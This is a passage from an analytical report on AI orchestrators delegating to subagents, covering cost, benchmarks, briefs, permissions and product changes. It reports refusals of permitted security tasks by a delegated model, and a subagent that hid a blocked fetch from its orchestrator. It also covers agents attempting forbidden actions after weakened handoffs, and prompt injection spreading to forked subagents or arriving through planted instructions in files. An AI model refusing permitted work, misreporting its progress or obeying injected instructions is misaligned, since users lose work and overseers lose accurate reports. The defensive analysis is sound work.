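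The orchestrator's model mattered more than the subagents' model. With Sonnet subagents, replacing the Opus orchestrator with Sonnet lowered the score from 85.4% to 66.5%. But the comparison doesn't hold total tokens equal, and Anthropic doesn't give costs, so the results don't show whether Haiku subagents were better value than one Opus agent that searched for longer.

Quesma, a software company, got worse results in August 2026 when it ran four models in Claude Code on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts at each. Fable 5 planned and delegated but wasn't allowed to edit files. Opus 5 did the work, Sonnet 5 reviewed it, and Haiku 4.5 gathered information. The four models together solved 78% of the tasks for $1,178, which put them seventh on the leaderboard. The top entry, a single model, solved 83.8% at about half the cost.

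Quesma describes four failures:

| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Refused work | Opus 5 refused three security tasks on all five attempts, but solved them in six out of six direct runs |
| Skipped reviews | The orchestrator called the reviewer in 76% of runs; 91% of those succeeded, compared with 43% of the others |
| An expensive model in the busiest role | Opus 5 accounted for 58% of the spending |
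| Too many handoffs | Runs with three to five handoffs succeeded 90% of the time at $2.41 each; runs with six or more succeeded 50% of the time at $9.51 |

The refusals are the clearest evidence that delegation itself did harm. Quesma couldn't establish their cause, but "find the secret" may look more suspicious in a short brief than in the original task.

The figures on reviews and handoffs are harder to interpret. The orchestrator called the reviewer mainly when the work seemed finished, so the reviewed runs were already more likely to succeed. The refused attempts also count as failures, and probably as unreviewed runs. Leaving them out would raise the success rate of unreviewed runs from 43% to about 50%. Many handoffs may result from failure, because an orchestrator tries again when a subagent doesn't solve the problem.

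Quesma's experiment also doesn't test cheap subagents, because Opus 5 did most of the work. It didn't include a run of the same models without delegation, and the other leaderboard entries used different models, so the lower score can't be attributed to delegation alone.

### Delegent: cheaper subagents without a loss

Gu and Lin (2026), in *Delegent*, a November 2026 paper, gave the subagents a narrower job. Their system also runs in Claude Code, but the main model writes the code and the final answer itself. Subagents on a small local model search the code, reproduce bugs, run tests and look for documents. The main model was GPT-6.1 Sol, and the small models were Qwen3.8-27B, which needs a workstation graphics card, and MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop:

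| Tasks | Sol for everything | Sol with Qwen subagents | Sol with MiniCPM subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50) | 46 solved, $0.24 per task | 46 solved, $0.11 | 47 solved, $0.13 |
| SWE-bench Pro (75) | 63 solved, $0.62 | 63 solved, $0.23 | 62 solved, $0.27 |
| DeepSWE (50) | 29 solved, $2.11 | 29 solved, $0.70 | 30 solved, $0.71 |
| Search questions (694) | 663 solved, $0.09 | 663 solved, $0.04 | Not tested |

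These costs cover only Sol. At commercial prices, Qwen would add about ten cents to each DeepSWE task, bringing the total to 38% of the original cost.

The small models couldn't have done most of these tasks by themselves. Working alone on 30 DeepSWE tasks, Qwen solved five and MiniCPM solved none. The small models were useful because Sol could easily check their reports. In the search tasks, the harness also looked up each quotation in the document that the subagent cited.

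The savings were largest on long tasks. On coding tasks where Sol alone needed more than 200 model calls, the median cost fell to about a quarter. On tasks with fewer than 25 calls, it fell only to about 60%, and 11% of those tasks became more expensive. Delegation also increased the median time on DeepSWE from 25 to 38 minutes.

However, the cheaper model isn't the only reason for the savings. "Sol for everything" was not a single agent in the strict sense, because it started subagents on 98% of the DeepSWE tasks, and these also ran on Sol. The system with small models also had a short instruction that told Sol to delegate investigation and testing, make the code changes itself, ask for brief reports and stop keeping a task list. Gu and Lin tested the instruction separately on the 50 DeepSWE tasks, with Sol's cost relative to the original setup:

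| Subagents' model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 solved, 100% of the cost | 34 solved, 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 solved, 55% | 29 solved, 33% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 22 solved, 51% | 30 solved, 34% |

Gu and Lin attribute about three fifths of the savings to the instruction and two fifths to the small model. That split depends on which change is made first. Adding the instruction first saves 40 percentage points, and switching to Qwen saves another 27. Switching to Qwen first saves 45 points, and the instruction then adds only 22.

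The table also gives some reason to doubt the claim that cheaper subagents cause no loss. With the same instruction, Sol subagents solved 34 of the 50 tasks and Qwen subagents solved 29. With so few tasks, the difference could be chance, but if it is real, some users should pay for the stronger Sol subagents. At the earlier exchange rate of five percentage points of success per dollar, the ten extra points would be worth $2, and Sol subagents cost only about 50 cents more per task.

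### Why the two experiments disagree

The most important difference is probably which work the subagents did. In Quesma's experiment, the orchestrator had to delegate every file change, so it handed off the hardest part of each task at least once. In *Delegent*, the main model kept that part and delegated work it could check easily. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found a similar split when agents rebuilt programs. Cheap subagents raised the score as planners but lowered it as programmers.

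The instructions differed too. Quesma's prompt mentioned a reviewer but didn't require a review, while Gu and Lin told the main model to check any fact before a fix depended on it. The baselines also differed, since Gu and Lin compared the same main model in the same harness with and without small subagents. Quesma used Terminal-Bench, where other multi-agent systems have also tended to do worse than single agents.

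The savings also depend on how the main model normally works. When Gu and Lin replaced Sol with Claude Opus 5.5, its cost on DeepSWE fell only to 69%. Opus 5.5 plans more than Sol before it edits and takes far fewer steps, which leaves less routine work to delegate.

In both experiments, people assigned the models to their roles in advance, so neither shows whether an orchestrator would have chosen well itself. A tester could find out by stopping a run just before a subagent starts, then continuing it several times with each available model. The right choice would be the model with the best average result after subtracting the cost of checking and repairs. A cheaper test is to change the listed prices. An orchestrator that keeps calling the same model after its price rises tenfold is probably choosing it by default.

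## Do agents give subagents the right context, tools and permissions?

Whichever model a subagent runs on, its work also depends on what it knows at the start, which files it can change and which tools it can use. Isolation means keeping these separate from what the orchestrator and the other subagents have. There are three kinds, each with its own benefit and cost:

| What is separate | What this prevents | What it costs |
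|---|---|---|
| Context: the subagent starts without the orchestrator's conversation | Old text distracting the subagent, and its long output filling the orchestrator's context | Writing a brief, and losing whatever the brief leaves out |
| Working files: the subagent edits its own copy | Subagents overwriting each other's changes | Merging the copies afterwards |
| Permissions: the subagent gets only some tools and folders | A faulty or manipulated subagent doing damage outside its own task | Delays or failure when it needs something it wasn't given |

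A subagent can have one kind of isolation without the others. Three subagents with fresh contexts may still edit the same folder, and a subagent with its own copy of the files may still be able to send email.

### Separate context

A fresh subagent doesn't see the orchestrator's conversation, so its brief has to include anything it needs from there. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's search subagent, Explore, also starts without the project's instruction file. If that file tells agents to ignore a folder of third-party code, the brief has to repeat the rule. Subagents also lack the tool for asking the user a question, so gaps in the brief are harder to fill.

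A fork avoids this problem by copying the conversation, but in Claude Code it also receives the orchestrator's exact set of tools. An orchestrator that forks to pass on more context therefore can't restrict the subagent's tools. Copying can also spread an attack. *When Child Inherits* (2026) shows that if malicious text enters an orchestrator's context, every subagent that starts with a full copy receives it.

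Orchestrators can also attach selected notes to a brief. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project that turns mathematics into machine-checkable proofs, these notes include a list of statements known to be false, with counterexamples. They may also include a memo from an earlier subagent that searched a library for useful results, so the next subagent doesn't repeat the search.

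Another option is to let a subagent keep its earlier context. *Persistent Retrieval for Conversational Agents* (2026) tested this with a subagent that looked up answers in a database. The full system, in which the subagent remembered earlier questions, had the lowest response time and cost because the subagent could reuse what it had already retrieved. Starting afresh for each question used the fewest tokens in total, but more of them were new text, which didn't qualify for the discount on stored text.

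### Separate files

Suppose one subagent fixes the parser in the crash example while another adds logging to the same file. Both read the original version. The first saves its fix, then the second overwrites the whole file with the original plus logging, which erases the fix without an error message.

Worktrees, a feature of the version-control system Git, can prevent this. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* describes a worktree as a separate working directory with its own files and branch but a shared history. Each subagent edits its own worktree, and the orchestrator merges the results. Git reports a conflict if two subagents changed the same lines, but it combines changes to different lines even when they don't work together. For example, one subagent might make the parser return an empty string where it used to return nothing, while the other logs an error only when the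 parser returns nothing. The error would then go unlogged, and only a test or a careful review would catch that.

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared worktrees with a shared folder in which the orchestrator assigned different files to different subagents and warned them not to interfere. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scores are out of 100:

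| Benchmark | Single agent | Shared folder with warnings | Separate worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite (writing Python libraries) | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |

On Commit0-Lite, where the existing files show how to divide the work, the warnings worked fairly well, and noise between runs could explain the remaining three-point difference. On PaperBench, the orchestrator had to work out the code's structure from a paper, and the shared-folder setup did worse than a single agent.

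The worktree teams also took slightly fewer steps than the shared-folder teams, so merging doesn't seem to have added much work. Most of the extra cost came from using a team at all. On Commit0-Lite, the worktree team cost $8.10 per task, compared with $1.90 for the single agent, and took more than twice as long.

By default, a new worktree in Claude Code starts from the repository's default branch, not from the version the orchestrator is working on. A subagent sent to test an unfinished fix could therefore test the old code.

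In interviews for *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 human developers who run several agents divided their code or tasks so that the agents wouldn't touch each other's work. One found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the work in sequence.

### Separate permissions

Least privilege means giving a subagent only the tools and files it needs for its part of the work. Common defaults are broader. Subagents in Claude Code inherit most of the main conversation's tools, and OpenAI states that Codex subagents inherit the current sandbox policy, which sets what an agent may read, change or reach over the network.

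Users of both harnesses can define a read-only subagent, and the orchestrator chooses from the available definitions. According to OpenAI's documentation from June 2026, permission changes the user makes during a Codex session also apply to new subagents, even if a subagent's own definition is stricter. An evaluator should therefore check which limits actually applied.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents often pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after the weaker one has temporarily failed. *FORTIS* (2026) found that when a request covers several items, models tend to use a tool with broad access, even though they could apply a narrower one to each item in turn. Both studies cover only the tools an agent uses itself, whereas an orchestrator also has to decide what to grant its subagents.

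### How ClawArena-Team scores an orchestrator

*CLAWARENA-TEAM* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from June, measures these grants directly. It has 41 scenarios from law, medicine, engineering, business and science, with 258 rounds in total. The user asks for something new in each round. Before 44 of the rounds, some files are added or replaced, which can make earlier answers wrong.

The orchestrator can read only text and open only some of the folders, so it has to create subagents to examine the rest, including images, recordings and videos. The benchmark therefore tests how well an orchestrator delegates, but not its judgment about whether to delegate. All orchestrators use the same pool of subagents, which run on two small Gemma 4 models, so differences in score come from the orchestrator.

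For each subagent, the orchestrator writes instructions and chooses a type of model, a set of tools and a list of permitted paths. Xiong and colleagues then compute five scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Task completion rate (TCR) | Share of rounds in which the result passes an automatic check |
| Tool-permission precision (TPP) | Share of the granted tool types that the subagent used |
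| Read-only compliance (ROC) | 0 if a read-only subagent received a tool that can change files, otherwise 1 |
| Workspace-permission precision (WPP) | Files the subagent opened, divided by files it was allowed to open |
| Modality-choice accuracy (MCA) | Whether a vision subagent opened an image or video, and an audio subagent a recording; text subagents always score 1 |

If a subagent may open all thirty contracts and use four tools, but opens ten contracts with two tools, its workspace precision is 33% and its tool precision is 50%. The overall Subagent-Management Score is

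$$\text{SMS} = \text{TCR} \times \frac{\text{TPP} + \text{ROC} + \text{WPP} + \text{MCA}}{4}$$

Claude Fable 5 completed 74.4% of the rounds. Its four management scores were 76.4%, 98.8%, 49.2% and 97.9%, which average about 80.6%, so its overall score is 0.744 × 0.806, or 60.0%. Good management can't raise the score above the completion rate. These are seven of the twelve orchestrators, with scores in percent:

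| Orchestrator | SMS | TCR | WPP | TPP | MCA | ROC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.0 | 74.4 | 49.2 | 76.4 | 97.9 | 98.8 | $92.80 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.8 | 69.8 | 45.7 | 69.8 | 96.7 | 95.9 | $23.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.0 | 63.6 | 47.5 | 79.9 | 95.2 | 98.7 | $43.30 |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.4 | 66.3 | 44.4 | 67.4 | 96.7 | 95.4 | $22.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.4 | 58.9 | 46.3 | 73.9 | 96.5 | 98.5 | $1.70 |
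| Gemma 4 31B | 43.9 | 56.6 | 37.9 | 79.0 | 95.5 | 97.7 | $3.50 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 15.3 | 34.5 | 11.7 | 22.4 | 57.2 | 85.8 | $0.80 |

No orchestrator reached 50% on workspace precision, so the typical subagent opened fewer than half of the files it had permission to open. Xiong and colleagues conclude that orchestrators' main weakness in managing subagents is granting permissions, rather than choosing subagents that can handle images or sound.

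The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. Text subagents always score 1 on modality choice, so an orchestrator that never starts a vision or audio subagent gets a perfect score. Xiong and colleagues found that orchestrators started few of these specialists, and that some relied on a misleading transcript instead of having a subagent listen to the recording, a mistake that doesn't lower the modality score.

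The overall score also mostly measures task completion. Leaving out GLM-4.7-Flash, the average of the four management scores ranges only from 76% to 81%, while the completion rate ranges from 57% to 74%. Each orchestrator ran the benchmark once, and a completion rate over 258 rounds has a standard error of at least three percentage points, so the order of the models in the middle is uncertain. Fable 5's result also partly reflects the work of Claude Opus 4.8, which replaced it 124 times when it declined a request.

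Cost varied more than 100-fold, while the overall score varied less than fourfold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 4.6 points below GPT-5.5 at about a twenty-fifth of the cost. This doesn't mean that DeepSeek delegated more efficiently, because the cost figures exclude the subagents and much of its cost advantage comes from a steep discount on stored text.

### Is an unopened file a mistake?

Evaluators have good reason to count unused permissions against an orchestrator. If one of the thirty contracts contains hidden instructions to copy confidential files elsewhere, a subagent that can also read the payroll folder can do more harm than one that can't. If the subagent never needs that folder, the orchestrator gains nothing by giving it access.

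But the orchestrator often can't know which files a subagent will need. Suppose it wants to find the one contract out of thirty that allows early termination. The subagent needs access to all thirty but may find the clause in the fourth contract it opens, which gives a workspace precision of 13%. To score 100%, the orchestrator would have to know in advance where the search would end. The subagent could also raise the score by unnecessarily opening the other 26 contracts.

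The ratio also gives every file and permission equal weight. Access to an unopened contract counts as much as access to an unopened payroll file, and permission to read counts as much as permission to delete. A better score would give more weight to sensitive files and to tools that can cause lasting damage.

Precision also doesn't measure whether a subagent received enough access. Xiong and colleagues count how often subagents tried to open something outside their permitted paths, though this count doesn't affect the overall score. Subagents averaged 0.48 attempts each under GPT-5.5, 5.78 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 11.44 under GLM-4.7-Flash. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had nearly the same workspace precision. The subagents ran on the same models in each case, so the difference probably comes from what the orchestrators granted, how they wrote the briefs and how much work they gave each subagent.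 A blocked attempt could mean that the orchestrator granted too little access or that the subagent tried to open something it didn't need, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging least privilege by how many attacks it prevents, how often it blocks legitimate actions and how much it burdens the user. For delegation, a tester could run each subtask several times with broad access and record which files the successful runs opened. If no successful run needed certain files, that would be good evidence that the grant was excessive, while access to a folder that different runs searched in different ways would count as reasonable. Xiong and colleagues report that generous grants didn't improve task completion, but they didn't repeat the runs with narrower grants, so their results can't show how much access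 an orchestrator could have withheld without causing failures.

### What a brief has to contain

A subagent can have all the right files and still fail because its brief leaves out a necessary detail. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark in which models build AI agents for businesses, gives a clear example. Claude Opus 4.8, the orchestrator, had to build an agent that reviews contracts. Each contract would arrive in a field called "file_data". The orchestrator had this information, but its brief to the coding subagent described the document text only as "whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote code that looked in three other fields, so the finished agent never read a contract. It scored 0.37, compared with 0.50 for another attempt in which the brief mentioned the file data.

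Srivastava and colleagues checked 292 attempts for this kind of error and sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause | Did the orchestrator know the detail? | Did the brief include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff loss | Yes | No |
| Elicitation gap | No, it never obtained it from the user | No |
| Implementation error | Yes | Yes, but the subagent still got it wrong |

Only handoff loss is a fault in the brief. It affected 29 attempts, and in all of them the brief left out the field name. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never left it out in 18 attempts each at tasks with attachments. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 left it out four times each, and three weaker models six to eight times each. On contract review, attempts with a handoff loss scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44, though part of this gap may be because weaker models left out the name more often. The true rate of handoff loss is probably higher,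 because the check covered only details that a program can find by searching for an exact name.

The simplest remedy is to give the subagent the exact specification as a file, so the orchestrator doesn't have to paraphrase it. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that a brief in ordinary language is flexible but depends entirely on how well the orchestrator writes it. Geng and Neubig's orchestrator instead fills in a structured form listing the files, functions and dependencies for each subtask, and software can check the form for missing entries.

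*AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of vague instructions, suggests that when there isn't time for a full brief, it should start with the limits on what the agent may do, then give the result it should produce, then any other useful information. In the benchmark's tests, unclear limits made agents less likely to comply, and agents rarely asked for clarification. The study didn't test the recommended order.

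A brief can also include a limit without making it binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to send a summary to a vendor before a security review has approved it. The reviewing agent correctly reports that approval is missing. The handoff to the next agent still includes the approval requirement, but as a formality, and that agent tries to send the summary.

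Subagents' reports to the orchestrator need the same care. In one case from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a subagent couldn't open the World Bank's website because the site blocks automated visitors. The subagent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept requesting the same data and the subagent kept getting blocked.

### Testing whether a brief is sufficient

Evaluators can test a brief by giving it to several new subagents and comparing the results. This is more direct than using a checklist, which can show that the brief has a question, a format and a stopping rule, but not that these are the right ones. Suppose five subagents receive the same ten contracts and a brief that asks for the "renewal date" without defining it. If some report the day the contract renews and others report the last day to cancel, the brief is ambiguous, even if the original subagent guessed correctly.

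To separate a bad brief from a hard subtask, the tester also needs a second group of subagents with the same brief plus the orchestrator's full history:

| Brief only | Brief and full history | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most succeed | Most succeed | The brief is sufficient |
| Most fail | Most succeed | The brief leaves out something important |
| Answers conflict | Answers agree | The brief is ambiguous |
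| Most fail | Most fail | The subtask is too hard, or the orchestrator lacked the information too |
| Most succeed | Most fail | The history distracts more than it helps |

With five subagents in each group, this would reveal only large differences, but repeating one subtask takes much less computation than repeating the whole task. The tester should also try more than one model, because a strong model may guess a missing detail that a weaker one can't. *Handoff Debt* (2026) uses a similar design for coding tasks that one agent starts and another finishes. At each of 181 interruption points, the new agent receives either the files alone, the complete record of earlier work, a prose summary, or structured notes. Three models each continue from every point with every format, which makes 2,172 runs.

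Once a brief has failed, a tester can add the missing details back to see which ones matter. Sun and colleagues did this with 64 weakened handoffs, running each one in two ways for a total of 128 runs per version:

| Version of the handoff | Agent recognised the limit | Agent tried the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| With all four details restored | 99.2% | 0.0% |
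| Without the instruction to stop | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Without the missing requirement, the person responsible or the safe alternative | 90.6–92.2% | 0.0% |

The last row combines three versions, each with one detail left out. Of these details, the explicit instruction to stop mattered most. The experiment deliberately used conditions that weaken limits, and the receiving agent had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative, so the 85.2% isn't an estimate for ordinary briefs.

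The same experiment shows that a good outcome doesn't prove the handoff was good. When Sun and colleagues left the handoffs unchanged but told the receiving agent to check for authorization, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. A test of outcomes alone would have passed almost all the runs with this instruction, even though the handoffs were as misleading as before.

A test of whether a brief contains enough information also needs to penalize length. Otherwise, an orchestrator could pass by pasting its entire conversation into every brief, which would lose most of the benefit of starting the subagent with a fresh context. To check for excess, the tester could remove one passage at a time and rerun the subtask. If the results stay the same whichever passage is missing, the brief repeats itself or contains more than the subagent needs.

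## What does excess delegation cost in products, and what has reduced it?

A subagent can be unnecessary even when its brief is excellent. GitHub found this in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. *How we made GitHub Copilot CLI more selective about delegation* (2026) describes how GitHub diagnosed the problem, what it changed, and how it tested the change on users.

### How GitHub found needless subagents

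GitHub had language models read complete session records to find where delegation helped and where it hindered the work. The models repeatedly found subagents working on tasks that were narrow, obvious or already fully described in the brief. Such a subagent could spend its time searching the repository for things the main agent already knew. In the crash example, it would begin by looking for a parser that the main agent had just read.

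Sometimes the main agent did nothing while it waited, so the repeated search also delayed the user. Subagents also made tool calls that failed because they used outdated file paths or looked in the wrong folder. In GitHub's example session, the number of failed calls rises from zero to five while the main agent is idle.

GitHub doesn't report what share of delegations were unnecessary, or how often a person agreed with the models' diagnosis. Reading the records this way can reveal a likely problem, but not how common it was.

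Language models also helped turn the diagnosis into a new policy. Under this policy, the main agent handles focused work itself, such as finding a file, reading it, making a change and checking it. It delegates when the work needs broad exploration, a separate context or parallel execution. It starts with the narrowest approach that could work, and returns to working alone once the task becomes focused again. While a subagent runs, the main agent should do other work. Each brief should include the user's request, the information the main agent already has, the part of the work the subagent is responsible for and what it should return.

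Before releasing the policy, GitHub ran existing benchmarks and a set of automatically generated regression cases, partly to check that the agent still delegated where subagents help. It then ran A/B tests, first among its own staff and then with the public.

### What the A/B test found

In an A/B test, some users get the new version while others keep the old one over the same period, normally at random. GitHub reports these changes for users with the new policy:

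| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Failed tool calls per session | −23% |
| Failed searches | −27% |
| Failed edits | −18% |
| Waiting time, 95th percentile | −5% |
| Waiting time, 75th percentile | −3% |
| Time subagents' models spent running, average per user | −12% |
| Failed searches by subagents | −15% |
| Quality | No decline |

The 95th percentile waiting time, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by 5%. GitHub attributes the gains mainly to fewer unnecessary handoffs, not to faster model responses.

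An A/B test gives much stronger evidence than one developer's impression that sessions got faster after a prompt change. The developer may have had easier tasks that week, or the model's servers may have been less busy. In an A/B test, these factors affect both groups, so they can't explain a difference between the groups.

The policy changed when to delegate, what to write in the brief and what to do while waiting, but GitHub didn't test the three changes separately. It also doesn't report how many subagents each group started, so the 12% drop in running time could come from fewer subagents or from shorter runs.

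The failure figures are also ambiguous, because GitHub counts failures per session, not per tool call. Agents that make 23% fewer calls will have 23% fewer failures even if each call is just as likely to fail. And if the two search figures count the same kind of failure, the main agent's own failed searches must have fallen by more than 27%, since those of subagents fell by only 15%. Avoiding needless subagents would then explain only part of the drop.

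GitHub gives no sample size, duration or margin of error, and doesn't name its quality measures. Its report of no decline is therefore consistent with a small loss in quality, or a larger one on the few tasks that need subagents. If 5% of sessions depend on delegation and their success rate falls by ten percentage points, the overall rate falls by only half a point.

### The price of an unneeded search

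GitHub doesn't report costs in money or tokens. The developer yunany90 measured them for one kind of task in November 2026, in *Claude Codeに「サブエージェントを使って」と書くのはやめよう*. In twelve questions, the developer asked Claude Code 2.1.318 to find every place in an open-source codebase where something happens, such as every function that creates a particular error. The developer had used a program to extract the 151 correct items, and had published the questions and scoring criteria before the first run.

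Some runs had only the question. In the others, an extra sentence told Claude Code to search through its Explore subagent, which ran at low, medium or high reasoning effort. With two models and three repeats, this made 288 runs:

| Condition | Haiku 5.5: items found | Haiku 5.5: cost per run | Opus 5.5: items found | Opus 5.5: cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 98% | $0.0056 | 100% | $0.16 |
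| Subagents, low effort | 97% | $0.0098 | 99% | $0.39 |
| Subagents, medium effort | 98% | $0.011 | 99% | $0.51 |
| Subagents, high effort | 99% | $0.012 | 100% | $0.48 |

Subagents also made the runs take two to three times as long. They had almost no room to improve the results, because the main agent already found nearly everything. The codebases were medium-sized, so subagents might still be worth using in a very large one.

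A bad instruction caused these costs, not the agent's judgment. Without the instruction, Claude Code started no subagents in the 72 runs, or in 504 runs of an earlier test. That was the right choice on these searches. In Lyu and colleagues' coding tests, Opus 5.5 did delegate in the same harness when the prompt gave it permission and the tasks were much larger.

In the same test, the first result that Claude Code returned did not contain the answer in 210 of the 216 runs with subagents. Typically it was a notice that the search was still running in the background. A script that read only this first result would have received at most 9% of the items. According to Anthropic, subagents' requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, so needless subagents also make subscribers reach those limits sooner.

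### Folding subagents into the main agent

People can also design over-delegation into a product. Anthropic's article *Building agents* (October 2026) describes how this happens in large companies. Each team builds its own agent, perhaps one for invoices, one for shipping and one for returns, and a central team adds an orchestrator on top. The subagents then match the company's organisation chart, whether or not the tasks divide that way.

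Anthropic reports that some companies end up with hundreds of overlapping subagents. At these companies, each team adds sentences to the main prompt until the rules conflict. Each team tests its own part, but nobody is responsible for testing the whole system.

Anthropic advises folding many of these subagents into the main agent. Their instructions become skills, which the agent loads when it needs them. Until then, its context contains only a short description of each skill. Tool search does the same for tools. The main agent can therefore use the shipping team's knowledge without handing off the task or keeping every team's instructions in its context.

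Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, summarises the recommended procedure:

1. Collect about ten sample tasks with known good results. A central team maintains the tests of the whole product, and the other teams maintain smaller sets for their own skills.
2. Start with subagents that wait for each other's results, use the same data or often run together.
3. Let the main agent keep the conversation and call the subagents as tools, which provides a baseline before anyone rewrites them.
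4. Fold in one subagent at a time. After each change, check which individual tasks now fail as well as the overall score.
5. Run every task several times.

The last step matters because, in one of Anthropic's examples, a fault appeared in only one of two runs. If a change breaks a task half the time, one run has a 50% chance of missing the fault, and five runs have about a 3% chance. But repeating the tests can't reveal a fault in a workflow that none of the ten tasks covers, so ten tasks are enough to begin with but too few to approve a change to a large product.

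The evidence for folding comes from Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, where a single agent with skills frequently produced better results than either a team of subagents or one long prompt, often with lower cost and less delay. At one company, the single agent ran about twice as fast. Anthropic doesn't name the companies or give quality scores, so readers can't judge how large or typical the gains were. As Cornelißen points out, the article also promotes Anthropic's migration tools. GitHub's percentages are much smaller, but they come from a better test.

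Folding subagents into the main agent can also go too far. One customer support agent became faster after the change, but it began answering a question about a delivery date without looking up the date, as the shipping specialist would have done. The handoff had been slow, but it ensured that an agent checked the shipping data. A rule that requires the lookup might fix this without bringing back the subagent.

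Anthropic still recommends subagents in three situations: when a single agent gets measurably worse because its context is too full, when parallel tasks benefit from fresh contexts, and when an agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions. According to Cornelißen's summary, tool choice starts to suffer at around 30 to 50 tool definitions in the prompt, although tool search can keep most of them out. A company that uses subagents should divide the work by the context each part needs, not by subject. A reviewer meant to start without the main agent's assumptions is a good candidate for a separate context.

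### What the orchestrator has to carry

Garg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, reaches a similar view in *The Orchestrator's Tax* from a single Claude Code session. Garg used four subagents to change one part of a program. Three of them took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, so running them together took about half as long as running them one after another would have.

Checking on the subagents unexpectedly put material into the orchestrator's context that the subagents should have kept out. The orchestrator suggested a status check, and the tool it used copied a subagent's entire raw record into that context, adding tens of thousands of tokens. A second check did the same.

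Garg argues that a subagent is useful mainly because it keeps material out of the orchestrator's context, more than because it saves time. Simon Willison (2026) had made much the same point in March, in a guide that warns against dividing work among dozens of specialists. By this standard, an orchestrator delegates badly if it hands off a search that produces a lot of irrelevant text and then brings that text into its own context.

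The extra text costs little money. If a 30,000-token record stays in the context for 50 more steps, the agent rereads 1.5 million tokens, which costs about 17 cents at the price Park and colleagues give for cached text with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Garg is more concerned that irrelevant text makes it harder for the model to pick out what matters, even when the context is far from full. Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment supports this for a small model, but Garg didn't measure it.

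The argument rests on one incident. Garg had no token counts for individual calls, and the claim that the status checks used more tokens than the subagents' duplicated work came from the orchestrator, when it was asked to criticise its own session. Garg therefore treats the claim as a hypothesis. However, the records did enter the context, and the running times are real.

The session exposed two other problems. Two subagents worked on different files in the same area, so both had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions. Garg concludes that tasks should stay together if they need the same understanding of the code. Another subagent ran a Git command that temporarily removes all uncommitted changes while others were still writing in the same folder. Nothing broke, but the command could have hidden the other subagents' work from them.

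Garg turned these lessons into four standing rules for the orchestrator. It should:

- prefer two to four subagents at a time, and consider merging tasks before starting five or more
- not fetch a full record to answer a simple question about status
- not let parallel subagents run Git commands that affect the whole repository
- treat overlapping files as a reason to combine tasks

The numbers fit Garg's own work with Claude Sonnet 5, and Garg warns against using them as general limits.

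After a later session, Garg was tempted to add a fifth rule requiring the orchestrator to get approval before every spawn. The problem in that session was that subagents don't automatically receive the skills the main agent has loaded. The orchestrator would not have learned this from an approval step, and Garg expected to start approving requests without reading them. Under the final rule, the orchestrator tells each subagent which skill files to load and needs approval only for large batches or when it is unclear which subagent owns a file.

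### The rules inside Codex and Claude Code

Harness makers write similar rules into the description of the spawn tool, which the model reads before it decides whether to delegate. Park and colleagues reproduce these rules for Codex 0.147.0 and Claude Code 2.1.309 from October 2026.

Codex's first rule is the need for an explicit request, which can also come from a project file or a skill. A request for thorough research or detailed analysis doesn't count. This prevents the model from treating "be thorough" as permission to spend several times as much. The remaining rules apply once the model has permission:

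| Rule in Codex | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Before delegating, decide what to do locally right now | Handing over the next necessary step and then waiting for it |
| Keep closely connected or very difficult work local | Handoff loss, and failures that the main agent has to repair |
| Give each subagent that edits code its own set of files | Subagents overwriting each other's changes |
| Don't redo work that a subagent has been given | Paying for the same work twice |
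| Wait for subagents "very sparingly" | An idle main agent |
| Delegate checking only if it can run in parallel and is likely to catch a concrete risk | Reviewers that add cost and delay but find nothing |

For coding, Codex is also instructed to prefer subagents that make a small, well-defined change over ones that only read and report. This fits poorly with OpenAI's general advice to use parallel agents mainly for reading. The preference is probably because the main agent still has to make the change after reading a report, but only has to review a finished patch.

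These rules may restrain the model less than the need for permission does. In Codex 0.147, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated every time Lyu and colleagues' prompt allowed it. If the spawn tool had the same description in those runs, its detailed guidance did not stop the model from delegating on tasks where delegation helped little.

Claude Code leaves more to the model but sets a cautious default: "When in doubt, don't spawn." Among the drawbacks of a fresh agent, its instructions list one that is missing from the Codex rules. A subagent that receives the main agent's hypothesis tends to confirm it, so a reviewer should get the code without the conclusion. The instructions also acknowledge that avoiding a useful subagent can be a mistake, because users pay again if the agent has to redo the work.

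Claude Code has stricter rules for its Workflow tool, which runs a script that can start dozens of agents. The model may use it only if the user has asked for work on that scale. The default guideline is fewer than ten agents per workflow. If a workflow would help but the user hasn't asked for one, the model may describe it, estimate the cost and ask whether to run it.

### Which error each remedy risks

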